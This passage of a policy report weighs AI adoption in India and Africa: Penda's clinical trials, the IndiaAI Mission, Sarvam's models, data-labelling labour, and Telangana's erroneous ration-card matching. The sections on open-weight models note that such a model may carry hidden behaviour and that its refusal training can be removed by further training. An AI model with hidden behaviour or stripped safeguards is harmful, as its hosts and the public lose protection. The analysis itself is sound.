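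Patients did not clearly do better. When Penda followed up, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI paid for the study, helped to analyse it and selected the reviewing doctors. A tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can also make care look better in the records than it was. Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here* urged caution about the results in March 2026, before a stricter trial had appeared.

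That trial, reported in Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues' *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics. The researchers randomly assigned the clinical officers to work with or without AI, and experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

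Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). These raw rates can mislead because the mix of clinics differed between the groups. The Kawangware clinic, for example, had 329 patients in the AI group and only 24 in the other. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish any benefit.

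The trial did not show that the tool was useless either. Treatment failed less often than the researchers had expected, which made a modest benefit hard to detect, and Penda's standards were already high. Reviewers again rated the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans as better in the AI group. Antibiotic spending was 15 cents lower per patient, while the model cost four cents per patient to run. A public clinic with weaker care might gain more, but the trial makes a large improvement unlikely at clinics like Penda's, at least within two weeks of a visit.

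Tutoring trials have produced clearer gains. *Disrupting Education?* (Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian, 2019) reports a trial in Delhi that offered places at after-school centres by lottery among 619 pupils. The centres combined small-group teaching with software that predated chatbots and matched questions to each child's level. After four and a half months, the lottery winners' maths scores were 0.37 standard deviations higher, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 64th. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Nigeria of a six-week after-school programme in which pupils used a GPT-4 chatbot with a teacher's guidance. Scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. In both trials the comparison pupils got no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from more teaching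 time.

### Why a capable model isn't enough

In the first month of Penda's 2025 rollout, clinicians who could see the tool's red warnings left the problems uncorrected almost as often as colleagues who couldn't, partly because the software was slow. Some clinicians also filled in the record after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, when advice came too late. The tool's effect grew only after Penda's engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds, and managers coached staff one by one and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers.

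Penda was also unusually well prepared, with electronic records since 2017. A clinic that keeps paper files has nothing for such a tool to read. In *Closing the Adoption Gap*, a 2026 report for the American think tank New America, Kapur and Rosenberg argue that the gap between what AI can do and what it does matters more than frontier capabilities. Drawing on interviews, surveys and case studies from the Global South, they describe governments and organisations short of money, administrative capacity and stable institutions. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds that organisations hesitate to rely on AI when nobody knows who is responsible for it. Rethink Priorities' *Enabling AI for Good* lists 60 possible barriers to socially useful AI projects in low- and middle-income countries, based partly on 13 expert interviews.

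If these are the main obstacles, pausing the development of frontier models would harm poor countries less than opponents of a pause fear. Penda chose GPT-4o, a 2024 model, partly because it answered quickly. Better models may well help clinicians more, but many clinics can't yet use the older ones.

### The price of a delay and the value of a safeguard

Suppose a chain of clinics with 1,000 patients a day, about the size of Penda, postpones AI Consult for 30 days to test it for unsafe advice. Agweyu and colleagues' best estimate is that the tool prevents five treatment failures per 1,000 patients. On that estimate the delay costs:

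30 days × 1,000 patients a day × 5/1,000 = 150 treatment failures

The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so the delay could cause as many as 390 more failures or prevent 30.

In the trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 42 of them unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. By the end of the earlier Penda study, about 35% of visits with the tool set off a red warning. At those rates, 1,000 visits a day would produce about 350 red warnings, so the testing would prevent an estimated 15 bad warnings a day.

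Nobody measured how often bad advice harms a patient. If one bad warning in ten caused a treatment failure, and testing removed half of the bad warnings, testing would prevent about 0.7 failures a day and make up for the 30-day delay in about seven months. If only one in a hundred caused a failure, making up for the delay would take more than five years.

Some safeguards can run without delaying the tool's use. Penda tracked the model's warnings while clinicians were using it and quickly reviewed any case in which a patient came to harm. Relying on clinicians to catch the model's errors is even easier, but the experts thought the clinicians had responded wrongly to 716 of the 1,000 warnings. Since the experts rated 918 of the warnings as safe and appropriate, many of these mistakes probably involved good advice that clinicians ignored or only partly followed. Coaching clinicians to use the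 tool might therefore help patients more than a month of extra testing.

### Sharing the benefits, and who would pay

Some proposals would provide AI as a public service. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) models its proposal on UPI, India's public payments system. Countries would share efficient models, datasets in many languages and common software interfaces. India's national supercomputers could host the first hub and give computing credits to partner countries. Indian taxpayers would then probably bear much of the early cost. The South Centre wants a Global Fund on AI to finance infrastructure, but doesn't specify who would contribute or how much.

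India already subsidises computing at home. Kumari reports that the government had allocated 9.3 million GPU hours by July 2026. That is enough to give each of the IndiaAI Mission's 237 projects 54 GPUs for a month, but it would keep the national pool of 45,000 GPUs busy for only about nine days. If the figure covers all the work the government has supported, a shortage of chips can't be the only constraint on Indian researchers.

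More money might not buy more chips quickly. The finance ministry's economists simulated ten years of data-centre building in India and found that, even with easy credit, operators spent much of that time waiting for GPUs. They intended the simulation as a stress test, not a forecast.

Under the tiered pricing Thigo asked for, AI companies or their richer customers would bear the cost. Drug makers already charge poor countries less for some medicines. But an extra pill costs little to make, while every AI answer uses computing power, so a very low price may be a subsidy that the company can withdraw. India could lose its free ChatGPT and Gemini plans this way. Falling costs make low prices easier to sustain. The price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (word fragments) between November 2022 and October 2024, according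 to The Indian Express. Buying for institutions can also be much cheaper than buying for individuals. At Penda's four cents a patient, the price of one $20 subscription would cover 500 patients.

The Oxford group also suggests patent pools, in which companies license their inventions together, and cheaper licences for poorer countries. Patent pools have widened access to medicines, but they would probably do less for AI, because the main barriers to copying a frontier model are its secret parameters and the computing power needed to train it. The compulsory technology transfer that the South Centre wants could include those parameters, but the United States would have to agree, since American companies hold most of them.

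### When adoption outruns redress

Fast adoption can also spread harm, especially where people have no easy way to complain. If a government used AI to check ten million welfare claims and the system wrongly rejected 1% of them, 100,000 families would miss out on money they were owed. Most might get it within weeks in a country with a working appeals office, but elsewhere many never would. A Business Standard editorial from February 2026 argues that India needs enforceable accountability and clear means of redress, because voluntary compliance will fail if companies profit from secrecy.

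Jaspreet Bindra, a supporter of rapid adoption who co-founded an Indian AI education company, told CNA that India should not slow general use, but should slow deployment where errors, secrecy or concentrated power could do permanent harm. Bindra's examples are hiring, credit, welfare, health care and workplace surveillance. This approach is similar to the finance ministry's plan to put binding duties on the riskiest uses.

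Bindra's list includes health care, where poor countries hope to gain most, so it may work better to judge a system by what it does than by its sector. AI Consult advises a clinician, who makes the decision and can see the patient again. Software that stops a pension on its own gives the pensioner no such protection, so it needs an appeals process before launch.

To draw that line, a government needs officials who can inspect an AI system and enforce a decision, and the governments that offer the weakest redress often have too few of them. India can probably draw it for some uses. A smaller country without the staff to inspect a welfare algorithm can still refuse to buy it and keep paying clerks to check claims.

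## The case that dependence on foreign models is the main danger

Rapid adoption creates another danger if the AI comes from abroad. Suppose a bank in Mumbai uses an American model to answer customers and check loan papers. The company that runs the model can raise the price, or switch to a new version that handles Marathi worse or refuses requests the old one accepted. It can also end the service, or the US government can order it to cut off access. In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to its two strongest models. Mint points out that the order treated a bank in Mumbai and a hospital in Nairobi alike.

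People who consider dependence on foreign models the main danger usually want sovereign AI, meaning models, computing power or data that a country at least partly controls. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, told the New Delhi summit in February that every government and hospital needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button", as Nolan reports in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Mistral sells an alternative to American models, so Mensch has a commercial interest in the argument.

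India can do little to make a cut-off from foreign models less likely. It can reduce its exposure by keeping those models out of services that must never stop, and its vulnerability by having a second model ready. Neither step requires building a frontier model, so the danger of a cut-off doesn't determine how much of the technology a country should own.

### What India controls at each layer

India is weakest in chips. American firms supplied all 38,000 GPUs that the government's IndiaAI Mission had assembled by early 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment essay *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026). Tata Electronics is building a chip factory in Gujarat for 91,526 crore rupees (about $11 billion). It will make 110- to 28-nanometre chips, according to TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Smaller numbers mean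 newer generations, and Nvidia's H100 is made with a 4-nanometre process. The factory could protect Indian carmakers from a chip shortage, but it can't make substitutes for Nvidia's GPUs. India has many chip designers, and the government is funding processors based on RISC-V, an open standard, but an advanced Indian design would still have to be made in a foreign factory.

India has more control over data centres, because it controls the land, the electricity and the law. But large cloud companies lease roughly 60% of the capacity, and centres that serve only Indian organisations account for less than 13%, according to Rhodium Group figures reported by Financial Express. The Core describes the Indian operators who lease to these companies as effectively property and power businesses, because the tenants control the software, the prices and the customers. An Indian regulator can require data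 in Navi Mumbai to stay in the country, but it could do little to keep an American model running there if the US government forbade it.

Indian companies own several AI models outright and keep the intellectual property even when the government has subsidised them, but most of the AI products Indians use are foreign.

Applications are India's strongest layer. According to Singh's *India's AI compute race*, Indian firms write the software and know the customers, and many start-ups adapt existing open models to jobs such as customer support. A start-up that builds on a closed foreign model controls every part of its product except the model. If it were cut off, the harm would depend on how quickly it could connect another model and test the result.

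### The IndiaAI Mission and its models

The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with 4,563 crore rupees for computing power and 1,971 crore for foundation models, the general-purpose models that developers adapt for particular uses. "Safe and trusted AI" got about 20 crore, or 0.2% of the total.

The Mission has spent far less than planned. It spent 19 crore rupees in its first financial year. The government budgeted 2,000 crore for the second year, then cut the estimate to 800 crore, according to the Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026). With 1,000 crore budgeted for the third year, the total comes to about 18% of the five-year sum.

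Most of the computing subsidy goes to companies that train models. *India Wants AI Champions, Where Is Its AI Industry?*, by Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, cites a count by the news site ThePrint of approvals up to 8 October 2026. Foundation-model builders received 83% of the committed money, while researchers and students received 0.8%, with some researchers getting 18 rupees.

The government has selected proposals for 12 large models that handle more than text and eight small language models, according to Asianet Newsable's *IndiaAI Mission*. The best known come from Sarvam, which the Mission supported with 247 crore rupees (about $30 million) in money and computing. Sarvam trained two models from scratch, with 105 billion and 30 billion parameters, and released the weights of both in March 2026. They support all 22 official Indian languages. In November two other companies, Soket AI and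 ZenteiQ, released three smaller models that can run offline, which would suit a defence office or a bank with strict secrecy rules.

ETV Bharat's *Sarvam Releases Indigenous AI Models It Showcased At AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that Sarvam's larger model scored 96.7 on AIME 2025, an American school mathematics competition. On a test of using software tools, it scored 68.3, compared with 65.8 for an OpenAI model. The article overstates the model's standing by placing it among the world's top reasoning models. CNA's *DeepSeek power, but at lower cost?* reports that at the launch, Sarvam compared the model mainly with open-weight systems of similar size, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. The makers of those 2025 models had already surpassed them. A school competition is also weak evidence of how well a model does the long software and research jobs on which the best models now differ.

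The scale of training gives another comparison. Soket's EKA-1 has 26 billion parameters and learned from 7.5 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb gives the computing work involved:

6 × 26 billion parameters × 7.5 trillion tokens ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations

Training EKA-1 took about a twentieth of the computing operations that outsiders usually estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Newer methods get more from each operation, so the gap in quality may be smaller. But Indian developers work at a much smaller scale than the American companies, and they also trail the leading Chinese open-weight models. Sarvam now sells access to several of those Chinese models alongside its own.

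### Jayant Sinha's case for getting near the frontier

Jayant Sinha, a former Indian minister who now heads an investment group, thinks good applications and small models won't be enough. Sinha (2026), in *Getting to the AI frontier*, gives five reasons for India to build models close to the best:

1. The owners of frontier models take a disproportionate share of the profits from AI.
2. They may raise prices once companies and governments depend on them, and a good domestic model would strengthen India's hand in negotiations.
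3. Frontier models matter for intelligence and defence. Running a foreign model on Indian machines helps, but India also needs influence over how the model is trained and updated.
4. Frontier laboratories keep researchers in the country and spread knowledge to universities and other firms.
5. Whoever pays for training sets its priorities, and foreign companies have little reason to put Indian languages and entertainment first.

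The security concern is the hardest to address without an Indian model, because a buyer can't fully inspect what a foreign developer trained into a model. The argument about languages is sound, but it supports building models like Sarvam's, which cost far less than a frontier programme. An Indian model would give customers leverage over prices only if they could credibly switch to it, and free Chinese models already give them some.

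Sinha puts the cost in the low single-digit billions of dollars a year for five to seven years. Even $2 billion a year would be eight times the IndiaAI Mission's average annual budget. It would also be about a fiftieth of what Goldman Sachs expected China's main technology firms to invest in 2026, and those firms are still behind their American competitors. Much of the Chinese investment pays for serving customers, so the comparison exaggerates the gap in training spending, but Sinha's figure still looks low.

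The target is 80 to 90% of the world's best performance on important benchmarks, which may be less useful than it sounds. If the best model gets each step of a job right 99% of the time and an Indian model 90%, the first would finish a 20-step job without a mistake about 82% of the time and the second about 12%. That gap may not matter for translating a government form, but it could matter a great deal for finding a flaw in a bank's software.

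Joshi concludes that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most nations, and the United Arab Emirates is the best evidence. It has reportedly spent $148 billion on AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024, more than a hundred times the IndiaAI Mission's budget. Yet it still needs American chips, and it reduced its ties with Chinese technology firms after the United States restricted exports to it in 2023. The Emirati case weakens the claim that a near-frontier laboratory would bring strategic autonomy, because that laboratory would train on chips that the United States can withhold. It doesn't refute Sinha's proposal, because Sinha isn't asking for complete sovereignty.

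### Why India's subsidised chips stand idle

Nearly 80% of the Mission's GPUs sit unused, according to an October 2026 analysis by the American research firm Rhodium Group, quoted in Financial Express. A senior government official acknowledged to reporters that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", and the companies that supply the GPUs may now sell capacity abroad at commercial rates, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026).

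Rhodium gives four reasons for the weak demand. India's IT companies serve clients in many countries and prefer global clouds. Few start-ups train models, and most of the rest build on foreign cloud platforms because that is quicker. Indians mostly use foreign AI products, which run on foreign clouds. Finally, capital is short, and Indian AI start-ups raised only $1.3 billion last year. Mint's *India's $25 billion deep tech bet* cites an industry association's estimate that only 2% of domestic investors can write a cheque for more than $10 million.

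The way the government hands out chips may add to the problem. An executive at the Indian Institute of Science's research arm told Singh that first-come, first-served allocation could favour institutions with staff who know how to write proposals. That would help explain why researchers have received so little while chips stand idle.

The government plans to add 10,000 GPUs and buy five years of their time in advance. If it bought every hour, it would have 438 million GPU hours to give away, 47 times what it had approved for all projects by the end of July. At 115 rupees an hour, the average price in the first three rounds, this would cost about 5,000 crore rupees, more than the Mission's entire computing budget. With this purchase guarantee, taxpayers would bear the loss from weak demand instead of the suppliers.

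Sinha could be right despite the idle chips, because a frontier model needs thousands of GPUs working together for months and the Mission's pool is spread across 15 providers. Sinha therefore wants dedicated clusters for a few companies. But the evidence in Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?* makes it unlikely that hardware is the main obstacle. A well-equipped Indian laboratory would still need experienced researchers, and customers willing to leave foreign products.

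### Three ways to depend less on one supplier

India is already trying three cheaper alternatives to a frontier laboratory of its own.

| Option | Protects mainly against | New or remaining risk | Who runs the filters and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models on Indian machines | Cut-offs, price rises and unannounced changes | Hidden flaws; removable safeguards; no guaranteed successor | The Indian host or user |
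| Pax Silica, a US-led alliance | Chinese control of minerals and components | Closer dependence on Washington; Chinese retaliation | Usually the American developer, for closed models |
| A network of middle powers | Reliance on one foreign supplier | Slow decisions; partners who put themselves first | Whoever the partners choose |

#### Open-weight models

On 16 November 2026, Sarvam opened Token Factory, a service that runs AI models on computers in India. It offers Chinese models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba, as well as Google's Gemma and Sarvam's own models. Sarvam was already processing more than 450 billion tokens a day with one DeepSeek model, according to Barik's *Why is Sarvam AI offering Chinese AI models*.

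Many Indians objected that Sarvam, a company the government had supported to build Indian AI, was selling Chinese AI. Its founders replied that private investors had paid for the chips behind the service, that the revenue would help fund Sarvam's own models, and that users' data would stay in India, as Rai reports in *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform*.

Sarvam's service hosting open-weight models is a sensible hedge against a cut-off. Once Sarvam has DeepSeek's parameters, DeepSeek can't switch that copy off or change how it behaves. Customers can also move between hosts. An engineer at Jarvislabs, an Indian competitor, found that Jarvislabs ran three of the same models at least as fast as Sarvam and charged less. A Kenyan hospital group could also use open-weight models without waiting for Kenya to train one. But DeepSeek can keep its next model closed,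 and the current one will gradually fall behind newer models.

Keeping a model in India doesn't make it trustworthy, as Barik also notes. It might contain a fault or hidden behaviour that its host doesn't know about. The host can also leak data. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan report that underground marketplaces sell users' prompts and the models' answers for around $1,000 a terabyte, and that some of this data could help an attacker find a bank's core systems. They say India has no mature security standard for companies that host models.

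Responsibility for safeguards also changes when someone downloads a model. The developer's training to refuse dangerous requests comes with the parameters, but anyone who has them can weaken it through further training. The developer's filters and monitoring stay on its own servers. If a hospital uses a Chinese model through Sarvam, Sarvam can filter the requests and the hospital can limit what the model does with patients' records. If the hospital runs the model itself, it has to do both. If a criminal downloads the same model, nobody filters the requests or limits what the model does.

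Legal responsibility is less clear. Open licences commonly disclaim the developer's liability, and a patient in Chennai would find it hard to sue a company in Hangzhou. A hospital can at least use its contract with the model's host to specify who tests the model, who monitors it for harm and who must withdraw it if something goes wrong.

#### Pax Silica

During the February 2026 summit, India joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance intended to secure supplies of chips, AI infrastructure and critical minerals. Other members include Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United Arab Emirates. At the signing, the American official Jacob Helberg said "we say no to weaponised dependency" (Singal, 2026, *Pax Silica membership positions India at the heart*).

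Ashok Chandak, who heads two semiconductor industry bodies in India, went further. He said in DT Next's *Pax Silica a ‘Silicon Shield’ for India to protect its digital sovereignty* that the alliance ensures no single nation can "switch off" India's growth by choking its chip supply. The alliance may well help if China restricts minerals or components, but it offers much less protection against the United States. The US order on Anthropic's models in June covered Indians even though India had joined the alliance four months earlier.

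Membership could also provoke China. Rhodium Group finds that Indian manufacturers still depend on critical Chinese inputs, and that Beijing is already obstructing India's efforts to diversify and could do more. Rhodium expects New Delhi to demand reliable access to frontier models in return for closer alignment. India has leverage because its IT companies could bring American AI to businesses in countries where American firms have little reach. Bhandari similarly urges India to ask what the world needs, and to stop thinking only about applications that run on other people's infrastructure (*Build, Not Buy*, 2026).

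#### Other middle powers

Sinha wants India to build a network of near-frontier laboratories with France, Britain, Japan, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and others. The members could share costs, and a company in one country could switch to another country's model if an American supplier withdrew. According to Nolan, the lack of concrete progress at the February summit disappointed people who had hoped it would start such a coalition.

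A smaller deal has gone further. G42, an Emirati state-backed technology group, agreed to build an eight-exaflop supercomputer in India. Indian law will govern the machine, and its data must stay in the country. The Indian government has ordered its own supercomputer, which is about a seventh as powerful if both figures use the same measure. Joshi calls the G42 deal an example of "managed interdependence", in which a country accepts some foreign dependence but spreads it among partners and keeps control where it can. Brookings recommends that governments also use technical standards and procurement to make it easy to change suppliers.

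The supercomputer adds a source of capital but still depends on American hardware, since its chips come from Cerebras, a Californian company. Most of Sinha's proposed partners rely on American chips too, so the whole network could lose its supply at the same time. The partners would also have to agree in advance on who gets computing power during a shortage, and countries that were waiting for Indian vaccines in 2021 have good reason to want that agreement in writing.

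## The case that the harm lies in how AI is already built and used

In 2021, officials in Hyderabad refused Bismillah Bee subsidised rice because a computer system had tagged her husband, a rickshaw puller, as a car owner. An Indian company had written the software and an Indian state government ran it, so less dependence on foreign technology would not have helped her.

People who start from cases like this think the burden of AI is already unequal. Workers in poor countries label data for low pay, foreign companies profit from what Indians and Kenyans type and say, and governments let software help decide who gets cheap food. On this view, talk of future catastrophe can hide these harms. *The LLM Mirage* attributes this partly to American policy, which has tended to measure danger by the computing power used to train a model. A 2023 presidential order set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations,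 far more than it takes to train surveillance and biometric systems.

### The people who label the data

A 23-year-old in Noida, near Delhi, spends eight hours a day drawing boxes around drones in video footage, frame by frame, so that software can learn to recognise them, according to ThePrint's *AI is creating lakhs of low-paying jobs in Gurugram, Noida*. Other Indian workers describe what cats are doing in short video clips, or transcribe conversations in Maithili. Content moderators do a related job, viewing posts that may break a platform's rules and removing those that do.

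Annotators at one Noida company, Anolytics, told ThePrint they earn 10,000 to 15,000 rupees a month for a six-day week. One who had worked there for four years earned 17,000. At eight hours a day, these wages come to roughly 50 to 80 rupees an hour, or less than a dollar. The annotators hand in their phones at the gate, and a team leader times their half-hour lunch. A sister company, Cogito Tech, replied that the phone rule protects clients' data, and denied that staff lose their jobs for taking three days off in a row.

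Pay varies widely across the industry. One subsidiary of Scale AI, an American data company, advertises $30 to $50 an hour for experts in subjects such as biology, while another, Remotasks, pays about one cent for tasks that can take hours, according to AFP (2025). Anthropic told AFP that it requires pay of at least $16 an hour for its labellers. That is at least 16 times the Noida rate, though nothing links the Noida workers to Anthropic.

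Some workers are glad to have the job. Chandmani Kerketta, who labels data at night and farms by day in the eastern state of Jharkhand, said it "helped me finish my studies" (EWN's *Rural India powers global AI models*). A wage that looks exploitative to someone in San Francisco may be the best available in a village. But Prasanto Roy, a technology policy adviser, told ThePrint that there will be fewer of these jobs as AI acquires more human knowledge.

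The supply chain makes it hard for data workers to complain. Arends's *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (2026) reports that the Dutch research group SOMO counted almost 500 companies in data collection and labelling, and found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries. BehanBox's *India's AI boom runs on women's unpaid care and cognitive labour* (2026) gives the example of someone at an outsourcing centre in Chittoor, in southern India, who works for a Hyderabad start-up that labels data for a company in London. A worker who isn't paid may not even know that the London company exists. Kenyans who worked for Remotasks didn't know that it belonged to Scale AI, according to Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*.

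### Who answers for the workers in Kenya

The best-known legal fight, in Nairobi, began over moderation of Facebook. Moderation is a different job from training a frontier model, but the same contractor, Sama, later labelled data for Meta's AI. Former moderators say they watched videos of child abuse and killings for hours without enough access to counsellors. Sama says it paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental health support, according to Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026).

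Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, sued Sama and Meta in 2022, and a group of 185 moderators followed in 2023. Meta argued that it couldn't be sued in Kenya because it had no activities there and didn't employ the moderators. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument in September 2024 (TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions*). In April 2026 the labour court ordered a Meta executive to appear for cross-examination. The order was only a procedural win, though allAfrica's *Kenya: Court Backs Facebook Moderators* presents it as a win for the workers. The group's case was back in court in October, and the judges had still not decided whether its allegations, including forced labour and human trafficking, were true (Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court*, 2026).

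Parliament may settle the question of responsibility first. In December 2024 President William Ruto said that Sama had come to him about its legal troubles, and promised that "nobody will take you to court again on any matter". Business groups wanted a new law to leave responsibility for outsourced workers largely with the contractor, while tech workers wanted the client to share it. The National Assembly passed the bill in August 2026, and in late September it was waiting for Ruto's signature, according to Business Day's *Inside Kenya's hidden deals with Big Tech* (2026). The outcome matters to the group because it is claiming $1.6 billion, or more than $8 million each, and a contractor probably couldn't pay even a small part of that.

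Publicity can also be risky for workers. In February 2026 Swedish journalists reported that Kenyan annotators were seeing intimate footage from Meta's smart glasses. In April Meta ended a major contract with Sama, and Sama announced 1,108 layoffs. PressAfrik's *IA au Kenya* reports that workers suspect a connection, which Sama's management has never confirmed, and that some of them blamed the colleagues who had talked to the press.

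A boycott of companies like Sama could therefore hurt the people it was meant to help. The Oversight Lab, a rights group that works on technology in Africa, instead wants compensation, investigations and tighter rules for outsourcing (Ngugi, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, 2026). Enforcing existing law on layoff notice would be a start. The Lab says Sama issued its layoff notice on 16 April and told staff to leave the premises by 22 April, which the Lab considers illegal (HapaKenya, *The Oversight Lab blasts Meta & Sama following 1,108 layoffs in Kenya*, 2026).

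India has no comparable case, but it has a possible legal basis for one. In 2025 its Supreme Court held that the constitutional right to life covers mental health. LiveLaw's *How India's Labour Laws Fail To Protect Workers Behind AI Content Moderation* argues for reading this principle into labour law. The ruling concerned educational institutions, so a moderator would still have to persuade a court that it binds employers.

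### Does India supply a third of the data?

People also contribute to AI without being paid, because companies can train models on what users type and say. Amitabh Kant's remark at the February summit is the usual evidence for how much India contributes, but news reports differ on what he said. Outlook Business reports that he said India contributes nearly 33% of the data that global companies use to refine language models. The Free Press Journal's *India Gives 33% More Data To ChatGPT Than US* (2026) quotes him as saying that India provides ChatGPT with "33% more data than what the United States of America do".

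These are very different claims. If Americans supplied 15% of ChatGPT's data, a third more would be 20%. The "third of all data" version probably began as a misreading of the comparison with the United States. Neither article gives a source for the figure.

The comparison is doubtful. India had fewer ChatGPT users than the United States at the time, so the average Indian user would have had to supply over a third more data than the average American. India now has more users, which makes the comparison more plausible today. But OpenAI doesn't publish how much of its training data comes from each country, and user counts aren't enough to work it out. ThePrint gives a similar-sounding figure, that India reportedly provides 36% of image and video labelling for some of the largest technology firms, but it also gives no source, and the figure measures labour rather than data. No available evidence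 supports the claim that India supplies a third of the data.

A more modest complaint, about who holds Indians' data, is better founded. Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that global technology firms' platforms hold the vast majority of Indians' digital data. *India is the AI world's most valuable unpaid intern*, a Bloomberg column in ThePrint, compares this to exporting raw materials for pennies and buying back the finished product. The comparison is only partly right, because data used to train a foreign model can also train an Indian one. India's real loss is that its own developers can't access the data the platforms hold. Indian users may also benefit if foreign models become better at interpreting what they say.

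Carnegie wants India to build public datasets in many languages. The column proposes that foreign companies offer computing power, chips and perhaps a share of revenue in return for data, and that they disclose what kinds of data they train on. Disclosure would cost the least. If companies also disclosed which countries the data came from, that would show whether Kant was right.

### How Telangana matched its records

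Telangana, a southern Indian state with more than 30 million residents, gives poor families cards for subsidised food. An urban family qualifies if it earns less than 200,000 rupees a year (about $2,400), owns no car or business, and has no member in a regular job. Officials used to check eligibility through home visits and documents. From 2016 they also had to consult Samagra Vedika, a system that the Hyderabad police had first used to profile people of interest. Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024) gives the most detailed account.

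Samagra Vedika searches as many as 30 government databases, in which clerks have spelled the same name in different ways. It therefore can't just look for identical entries. It uses a technique called entity resolution, which Amnesty International (2024) explains in stages:

1. The software cleans the records and groups those that might match, so that it doesn't have to compare every possible pair.
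2. It scores the pairs in each group for similarity. Telangana appears to use names, addresses, dates of birth, phone numbers and fathers' names.
3. It treats pairs that pass a chosen threshold as the same person and joins their records.

If the joined record breaks one of the rules, the system marks the family ineligible. The system matched Bee's husband, Syed Ali, to a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali.

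A stricter threshold would have prevented some mistakes of this kind, but it would also have missed more real car owners. Amnesty suspects that governments tend to choose looser matching because they need an expensive system to find enough fraud to justify its price. Nobody outside the government and the supplier, Posidex, knows where Telangana set the threshold.

Even an accurate system can exclude many people wrongly. Suppose it checks a million families, of whom 50,000 own cars. It catches 95% of the owners and wrongly tags 1% of everyone else. It would be right about 98.8% of families, but among those it tagged as owners the share of mistakes would be:

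9,500 ÷ (47,500 + 9,500) ≈ 17%

One in six of the families that lost their food would have done nothing wrong.

### Who lost food, and how the errors came out

Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected 142,086 applications, all without notice. Samagra Vedika can't account for every cancellation, since it didn't exist until 2016. Some of the families were probably ineligible.

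The affected families had to find the errors themselves. Bee lost her card in 2016 and applied to renew it, but officials didn't refuse her application until 2021. With help from a charity, she traced the car's registration number to its real owner. The officials admitted the mistake, then refused her again, wrongly claiming that her family earned too much. Maher Bee, another Hyderabad resident, applied in 2018. Officials refused her in 2021, also citing a car, although polio had left her husband unable to drive. In November 2023 a court found her eligible, but she had to wait until the state next issued cards. Meanwhile she was paying about 10 rupees a kilo for rice instead of three.

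Officials could overrule the system if they gave reasons and evidence, but they often sided with it. S.Q. Masood, an activist at the charity, took the cancellations to India's Supreme Court. The judges heard that the state had used 17 parameters and given families no hearing (Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards*). In April 2022 they ordered field checks of all of the about 1.9 million cancelled cards and said the state should have been more cautious (The News Minute's *Should be cautious SC pulls Telangana over 19 lakh cancelled ration cards*).

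About 492,000 families applied for a new check. By July 2022 the state had processed 205,734 applications and approved 15,471, or 7.5%. That rate shouldn't be applied to all 1.9 million cards, because families who thought they had a good case were probably more likely to apply, and others may never have heard about the check. The count also doesn't separate software errors from errors in the underlying data. But the state's own officials found that more than 15,000 households without cards were entitled to them.

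Jayesh Ranjan, the top official in the state's IT department, called the old system of home visits opaque and corrupt, and said that departments had tested Samagra Vedika on samples and found it highly accurate. The state has not published data that would let anyone check this. It refused requests for the source code because Posidex had rights over it. Amnesty spent a year trying to test Posidex's general matching product with made-up records, but gave up because access cost too much.

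In January 2024 the state was using the same technology to issue new cards (South First, *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*, 2024). By 2026 a civic group was making the opposite complaint, that too many households received free rice, reportedly nearly 85% of them (Hyderabad News Hunt, *Free rice scheme irregularities flagged by FGG in Telangana*). Giving rice to families who could pay for it wastes public money but doesn't harm those families, whereas a family wrongly refused rice may go hungry.

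### What the case says about frontier AI

Samagra Vedika was a record-matching system from 2016, not a frontier model, and no American or Chinese AI company had any part in the case. Limits on frontier training would not have stopped the system. Its error rate is also no guide to how often a current model would confuse two men called Syed. A current model might do better, since it can read whole documents and take account of how Indian names vary.

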